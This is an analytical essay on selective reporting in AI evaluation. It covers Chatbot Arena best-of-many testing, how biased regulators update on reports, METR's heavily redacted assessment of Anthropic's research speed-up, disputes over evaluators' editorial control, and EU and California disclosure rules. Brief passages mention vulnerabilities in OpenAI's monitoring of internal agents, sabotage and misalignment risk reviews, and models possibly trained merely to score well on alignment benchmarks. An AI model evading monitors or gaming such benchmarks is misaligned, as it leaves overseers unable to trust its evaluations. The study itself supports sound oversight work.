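The best-documented case of such selection in AI concerns how much people like a model's answers rather than its safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

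Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard let providers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" measures how much a developer gains on Chatbot Arena by entering several versions of a model and reporting the best score. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates choosing the best of many versions, but it gives two different estimates of the gain: about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings, and about 50 points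 from 20 versions in the main text.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies' scores overlap, and that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

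These estimates are closer than they look. The identical copies' scores have margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. The operators' figure of 11 points implies roughly half as much random variation, which is plausible with more votes. The 100-point figure is much harder to explain by luck alone.

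Providers still gain an advantage from choosing the version that voters like best, even after new votes remove the effect of luck. LMArena considers that choice useful because it helps providers find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison objects that the community could use the unpublished scores to judge how well providers are building useful models.

The tested version may also differ from the one people get. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

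Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. The leaderboard is now called Arena, and its policy still allows providers to test several versions and withdraw them (Arena, 2026). If a model was tested before release, its score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes serve as a fresh run and protect readers from lucky scores, but readers still can't see the unpublished scores.

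This evidence shows that large developers will test many versions and publish one score when the rules allow it and a good score is valuable, but it does not prove that developers select among safety tests.

### When known selection helps the reader

Selection destroyed the value of the pass-fail test, but it does not always harm a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with an evaluator who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on the distribution of the random errors. It helps if they follow a normal distribution, harms if they follow an exponential one, which has a longer upper tail, and makes no difference if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which lies on the boundary between the two cases.

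When errors are normally distributed, the highest of several scores varies less than a single score. It is too high on average, but an evaluator who knows the number of runs can correct for that. When errors are exponentially distributed, the highest score varies more than a single score because it is often an extreme result.

Suppose a test gives a numerical score, safe models score two points higher than hazardous ones on average, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. With the usual prior and payoffs, the regulator's expected payoff is as follows.

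| Runs | Regulator sees every score | Regulator sees the highest and knows the number of runs | Regulator sees the highest and assumes one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Even the unwary regulator gains slightly from a second hidden run. Di Tillio and colleagues find that this can happen when an evaluator starts out strongly inclined to reject. Selection then leads it to accept many more good candidates and only a few more bad ones. With five runs, the regulator is much worse off.

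The comparison is always with a single random result. A regulator that can get every score should do so, as the first column of payoffs shows. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a case where an evaluator is better off allowing selection, because evidence is costly to produce and a researcher may take part only if they can choose which results to show.

Pass-fail results offer less room for such gains, because a model that has passed once cannot score any higher. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a setting in which every quantity takes one of two values. An evaluator who would lose a lot by wrongly accepting is worse off when the researcher reports selectively. A regulator that would release by default can be better off. At a prior of 0.05, knowing that the developer reports the better of two runs raises the regulator's payoff from 0.765 to 0.779,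 because a reported fail then means that both runs failed, which is much stronger evidence of a hazard than a single fail.

Uncertainty about the number of runs reduces these gains, though Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal errors the evaluator often still does better than with one random result. Evaluators may also fail to allow correctly for selection. In *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, a laboratory test of this theory, subjects playing researchers selected results as predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory. Researchers always benefited from being able to select results.

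### Readers who don't follow Bayes's rule

A regulator might know exactly how the developer tested and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that concavification still works for many such readers, provided that the reader's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior. The sender can then work out what the reader would do at each correct posterior, plot its own resulting payoff, and concavify that as usual.

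They also show that an updating rule qualifies if and only if the reader's belief after a report depends only on how likely that report is for each type relative to the others. The belief can't depend on the report's wording or on the other reports the sender could have issued.

Conservative updating, in which a reader moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, passes this test. If the regulator moves 80 percent of the way, it releases a model only when the correct posterior is 0.05 or lower, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. Its bias has the same effect as committing to a threshold of 0.05. But if it moves less than two-thirds of the way, even proof of safety will not persuade it to release the model.

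Base-rate neglect, which gives the prior too little weight, and overinference, which gives the evidence too much, also qualify. The table shows the developer's best result against each kind of regulator.

| How the regulator updates | Highest chance of release for a hazardous model | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 25.9% | 0 |
| Moves 80 percent of the way to the correct posterior | 12.3% | 0.37 |
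| Takes the square root of the prior odds | 17.0% | 0.24 |
| Squares the likelihood ratio | 50.9% | −0.67 |
| Treats five copies of one finding as independent | 76.3% | −1.36 |

Base-rate neglect helps the regulator here only because it pulls a prior of 0.3 up towards 0.5. It would pull a prior of 0.8 down and make the regulator too lenient. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two of these rules with invertible distortions are ranked in the same order in every persuasion problem, so Bayes's rule is not always the reader's best protection against a persuader.

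The last row of the table describes correlation neglect, which fails their test. The regulator's belief depends on how the developer presents a finding, so the correct posterior no longer determines it. By including enough copies of a finding, the developer could get nearly every hazardous model released. A reader who takes each section of a report separately and averages the conclusions fails the test for a similar reason.

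Even for rules that pass the test, the method covers only a single round of reporting. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that several reports in a row can work better than one on a biased reader, whereas the sender gains nothing by spreading reports out for a Bayesian reader. Suppose the regulator moves only halfway to the correct posterior after each report. One proof of safety lowers its belief that the model is unsafe from 0.3 to 0.15, which is not enough for release. If the developer presents the same proof again and the regulator treats it as new, the belief falls to 0.075 and the regulator releases the model.

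Such a regulator also never becomes certain of a hazard, so a developer with a bad first report can try again. According to two recent papers cited by Azrieli and Das, an updating rule protects a reader from this tactic if it gives the same final belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. A regulator could get some of that protection by returning to its original prior and reassessing all the evidence together whenever the developer submits something new.

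## Who controls publication in 2025 and 2026

A regulator can correct for selective reporting only if it knows how developers and evaluators decide what to publish. In 2025 and 2026, those decisions depended mostly on private agreements whose terms varied by assessment.

### METR's work at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

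*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this, so Anthropic cannot have been reacting to one. But Anthropic presumably already knew the division, and outsiders can't tell whether the answer would have been unwelcome.

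Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published assessment, with or without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that most of its best evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

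METR's main public measurement is an index combining Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader with only these surviving figures could believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR concluded "around twice", and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgement rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot weigh, and according to Brinsa the team was not unanimous.

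The earlier model of a marked redaction fits this case fairly well, except that readers here also have a verdict from people who read the missing passage. In the theory, a trusted verdict can be as useful as the evidence to a reader with one decision to make, because a rule never needs more reports than the reader has actions. But the evaluator has to use the same threshold as the reader. Suppose the full evidence put the probability of hazard at 0.07 and the evaluator called the risk "low". A regulator that permits release below 0.1 would be right to permit it, and one that permits release only below 0.05 would be wrong to, but neither could tell from the word "low" whether the probability was below its threshold.

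Readers also have to judge how independent the evaluator was. In the earlier model of an evaluator that may give way, a report of safety needed at least a 20/27 chance of being free of the developer's influence. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither disclosure shows that METR softened anything, but both help readers estimate the chance that its report was free of influence.

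### Why an honest redaction can still be bad news

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the earlier redaction example, developers with safe models had real secrets and developers with hazardous ones pretended to. But a redaction can be informative even when nobody is pretending, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research is presumably most valuable to rivals when the speed-up is large, which is also when it is most worrying.

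Suppose developers redact only true trade secrets, and that the key results contain such secrets for 60 percent of hazardous models and 20 percent of safe ones. At a prior of 0.3, the probability of hazard after a redaction is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

The percentages are invented, but a person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

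The redactions in METR's case should shift a reader's beliefs by less than this, because METR's alarming conclusion is already public. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further. He treats the public benchmark figures as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and infers that the full case is stronger. That inference is reasonable if METR chose its conclusion to match all the evidence it had seen, but it doesn't show how much stronger the full case is.

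### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare a company's public wording with the private document behind it. In the August 2026 edition of its Risk Reports on its own models, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated to investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

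The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

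A company with a speed-up of 1.97 makes 1.97 years of ordinary progress in a year. That is about eleven days of ordinary progress less than a speed-up of 2 would give, and about eight months more than a speed-up of 1.3 would. The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it only distinguished 1.97 from 2 and did not let readers tell 1.97 from 1.3.

In the theory's terms, the sentence was certainly a garbling, since anyone with the private report could have written it and nobody could reconstruct the report from it. It is harder to say whether it was pooling, which means giving the same report for different underlying facts. It was pooling if Anthropic would also have used those words for a central estimate of 1.3, for which they would have been just as accurate.

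Suppose the same sentence would have appeared whether the private evidence left a 5, 15 or 40 percent chance that the true speed-up is 2 or more, and that an outsider considers these three cases equally likely. A reader who understands this puts the chance at 20 percent. A reader who takes the sentence as proof that the speed-up is below 2 puts it at zero. If the private evidence points to 40 percent, both estimates are too low, and a government that relies on either one and would step in at one-third does nothing. The first reader has still reasoned correctly and will be right on average over many such reports, while the second will be wrong whenever the speed-up is 2 or more.

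According to Mowshowitz, the documents that Anthropic published with later models gave actual estimates, of at least 1.5 for one model and about 1.7 for another. These may not measure quite the same thing as the Risk Report did, but a company determined to hide every value below 2 behind one phrase would probably not have published them. There is also no evidence that Anthropic chose its wording to leave readers just short of some threshold, as a sender does under the best rule, and one sentence is not enough to infer the rule that produced it. At most, the wording had the effect of pooling values below 2 for readers who had no other information.

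METR partly undid this on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the August report had waited almost twelve weeks to learn this. The basic theory does not model time, so it treats a late report as equal to a prompt one. But leaving the public with its earlier beliefs for twelve weeks matters when a company's models may be improving at twice the old rate.

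### From vetoes to redactions

The November terms gave METR more freedom than some earlier ones. On 20 October 2026, METR published a lighter review of another part of the same Risk Report, based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

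Unlike a right to redact, a veto does its damage when no review is published. Suppose an outside review is as accurate as the test in the running example, which flags 80 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and the developer vetoes every unfavourable review. A published favourable review still leaves the probability of hazard at 0.087. But if only half of all models get a review and readers can't tell which, then out of every 100 models, 50 are unreviewed and 15.5 have a vetoed review. Of these 65.5 models, 27 are hazardous, so the probability of hazard for a model with no published review is about 0.41, compared with 0.774 for a model known to have failed. The regulator blocks release in either case. An agency that opens an investigation at 0.5 would have investigated the failed models if their reviews had been published, but under the veto it does not.

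The power to edit has the opposite effect, because readers must discount what they see. Jurkovic and colleagues addressed this by stating that Anthropic had removed nothing. Without that statement, readers might not be able to tell an unedited review from a heavily cut one, but they can rely on it only as far as they trust METR.

METR has had similar roles since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. It also shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of it. A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted texts can tell the public whether the redacted parts matter.

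The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in early 2026, split control differently. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. When announcing the results, METR said the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but had no editorial control. It added that no company had withheld information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. So a right to redact does not necessarily remove most of the evidence, though it later did at Anthropic. The November project was about research speed, where useful evidence and valuable secrets are much harder to separate.

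All these statements concern material cut from a draft, so they don't cover evidence that a company never put in the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, yet relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. A rule about marking redactions would not have revealed these omissions to readers. METR did not assess whether the omissions were appropriate.

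In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The review shows that METR does not always give way and that some bad news gets published, but we can't tell from one review what share does.

### The dispute over editorial control

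In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Citing two people familiar with the discussions, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory might carry its secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

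According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

The pledges can be reconciled with the redactions because Amodei's promise covers key findings but leaves the evidence under the company's control. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely. However, an evaluator that is free to write what it wants but has no control over which evidence it can publish can persuade only readers who trust it.

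The companies also choose their evaluators. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentioned early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's requirements include expertise and independence, and it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Still, choosing an evaluator is close to choosing a disclosure rule. If one evaluator clears 10 percent of hazardous models and another clears 25 percent, a developer that needs a "no concern" report has a reason to hire the second. A regulator that knows each evaluator's record isn't harmed, because it can discount the lenient one's reports, but nobody yet has enough cases to establish such a record for frontier models.

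### Governments that ask and can be refused

A government's own test protects it against the worst reporting, but only if the developer lets it have the model.

In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not get access to new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In December, Anthropic said that it looked forward to continuing its work with the institute.

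If a developer openly refuses to let a government test its model, the unravelling argument suggests that the government should treat the refusal as a form of silence and become suspicious. The consequences for the developer depend on the government's powers. A regulator whose permission the developer needs can block the model until the regulator has tested it, while an institute that tests by invitation can only say that it was not invited.

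On 27 November the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the omitted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and that Anthropic could not give the committee this material or the unredacted report. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

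The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee.

Byrne is distinguishing between public and private reports. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the evidence is what rivals would do with it. That is a good reason to keep it out of a public document, which rivals can read, but a weaker reason to keep it from a committee that promises secrecy. The remaining risk is a leak, and White does not discuss in the letter how likely that is. Even if the committee gets its copy, the public will have to take one more body's verdict on trust. That verdict would still have some value, because Anthropic does not choose the committee's members and cannot end their access to Parliament.

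Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have published otherwise. Only a voluntary scheme has to make such concessions, because developers can leave it. Mowshowitz also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the evidence without the company's consent.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now set a minimum for disclosure, and all of them let the developer edit what the public sees.

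The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must prepare a model report before putting one of the most capable models on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards.

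The random samples are the most interesting part for persuasion, because a developer that must draw examples at random can't pick the ones that make a test look better than it was, as described in the section on hidden selection. The developer still decides which evaluations to run.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

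This resembles the right that METR negotiated, except that the developer describes its own redactions. METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing passages, and a developer has less reason to volunteer that. The duty to keep the unredacted original may matter more, because a regulator that obtained it after an incident could compare what the developer knew with what it published. Arieli and colleagues' condition makes this kind of audit possible.

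SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer's published claims are slightly more credible than cheap talk. The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's stricter duties. The model of falsified tests implies that a fine that small would support very little trust by itself.

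New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to require large developers, from 1 January 2027, to publish information about their safety practices and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The table compares these rules with the main private arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to examine | Who can edit | What readers learn about omissions | Closest model |
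|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only what a reviewer may later disclose | Garbling by the sender |
| METR's review, 20 October 2026 | METR, from the company's internal report alone | Anthropic, which could also veto publication | METR's statement that nothing was cut | Disclosure with the option of silence |
| METR's report on four companies | METR, with the companies' agreement | Companies approve non-public evidence; METR controls the text | Whether the missing evidence mattered | Marked redaction |
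| METR's assessment, 5 November 2026 | METR, within what Anthropic agreed to share | Anthropic, for any non-public information | That cuts occurred and which findings rest on them | Marked redaction plus a verdict |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within the Code's requirements | Developer, for the public summary | Little for the public; the AI Office gets a fuller report | Separate reports to two audiences |
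| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer, for listed reasons | The kind of redaction and the reason for it | Partly verifiable disclosure |

In all six arrangements, the developer knows the results before it has committed to a complete rule for what it will disclose. The laws come closest to such a rule because they fix some contents in advance, but the developer still decides how much detail a "summary" contains. The theory of binding rules therefore gives upper limits for all six arrangements, and these hold only for readers who understand roughly what each arrangement allows.

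### Findings that lead to no visible action

The theory assumes that readers act on their beliefs. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 findings as adverse because each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.

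Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, Casper and colleagues looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86 percent). They found some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in one case.

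These figures rely on public records, so they could miss problems that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The same secrecy that hides test results would also hide the repairs. METR's work at OpenAI shows how hard it is to check repairs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. The sample also starts from published reports, so it excludes findings that companies kept unpublished.

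Still, the result calls for a change to the main example. There, the regulator blocks a model unless a report persuades it otherwise. At present most models go ahead unless someone steps in. At a prior of 0.3, releasing everything gives the public an expected payoff of −2.00. Now suppose a perfect test identifies every hazardous model and publishes the result, and that someone prevents the harm with probability a. The expected payoff becomes

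0.7 − 2.7(1 − a).

If the response rate a is 1, the payoff is 0.70, the full value of disclosure. If a is 25/179, the share of significant findings with a documented response, the payoff is about −1.62, and the test delivers 14 percent of its potential benefit even though it is perfect and fully public. The payoff reaches zero only if a is at least 20/27, or about 74 percent. This equals the cutoff for an evaluator's independence, because in both cases the gains from safe models can offset the harm from at most 7 in 27 hazardous ones. The −1.62 illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate actual harm, since the true response rate may be well above 25/179 and a finding is not the same thing as a hazardous model.

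The developer also gains less from hiding a bad report when the report is less likely to lead to action. If a bad report always blocks release, hiding it is worth 1 to the developer. If it leads to action 14 percent of the time, hiding it is worth 0.14. If nobody ever acts, the developer does equally well whatever readers believe and has no reason to persuade them. When action is rare, published criticism is weaker evidence of an evaluator's independence than it seems, because the developer had little to lose by allowing it. For the same reason, it is less likely that a company redacts mainly to influence a regulator. Rivals, customers and investors do act on what they read, and Anthropic names rivals as its concern.

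Little depends on publication terms now, but that could change quickly. A law that tied a model's release to its test results would make bad results more valuable both to find and to hide. Terms that work tolerably now may then fail.

### Secrecy and open evidence

The argument for confidentiality is partly about safety. Anthropic says that some of its information would be useful to malicious actors, and a detailed account of how a model fails its tests could help people misuse it. Information about compute and training is also commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. For anyone who fears that AI is advancing too fast, that would harm the public as well as Anthropic. The argument also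 suits a company with trade secrets, and outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell how much of the material it applies to.

Anthropic's answer is to give the evidence to trusted evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this can be enough. Cotra argues that "verifying" and "auditing" require standardised claims that an auditor could find true or false, and that companies don't make such claims. For instance, companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra argues that the field has to develop its standards first, and that it can't do so while everyone relies on opaque judgement.

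This objection is stronger than a general preference for openness, because a verdict can replace the evidence only if readers broadly know what the verdict means. Financial auditors can give a one-line opinion because their readers have that understanding. When METR finds it "plausible" that a threshold was crossed, readers have no comparable convention for judging whether that means a 20 percent chance or a 60 percent chance.

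When informed colleagues can read a threshold differently, a developer has room to choose the reading, even if it discloses every test result. After reading METR's November assessment alongside Anthropic's scaling policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's formal review, which covered the models of mid-July, found it only plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. The different dates may explain part of the disagreement.
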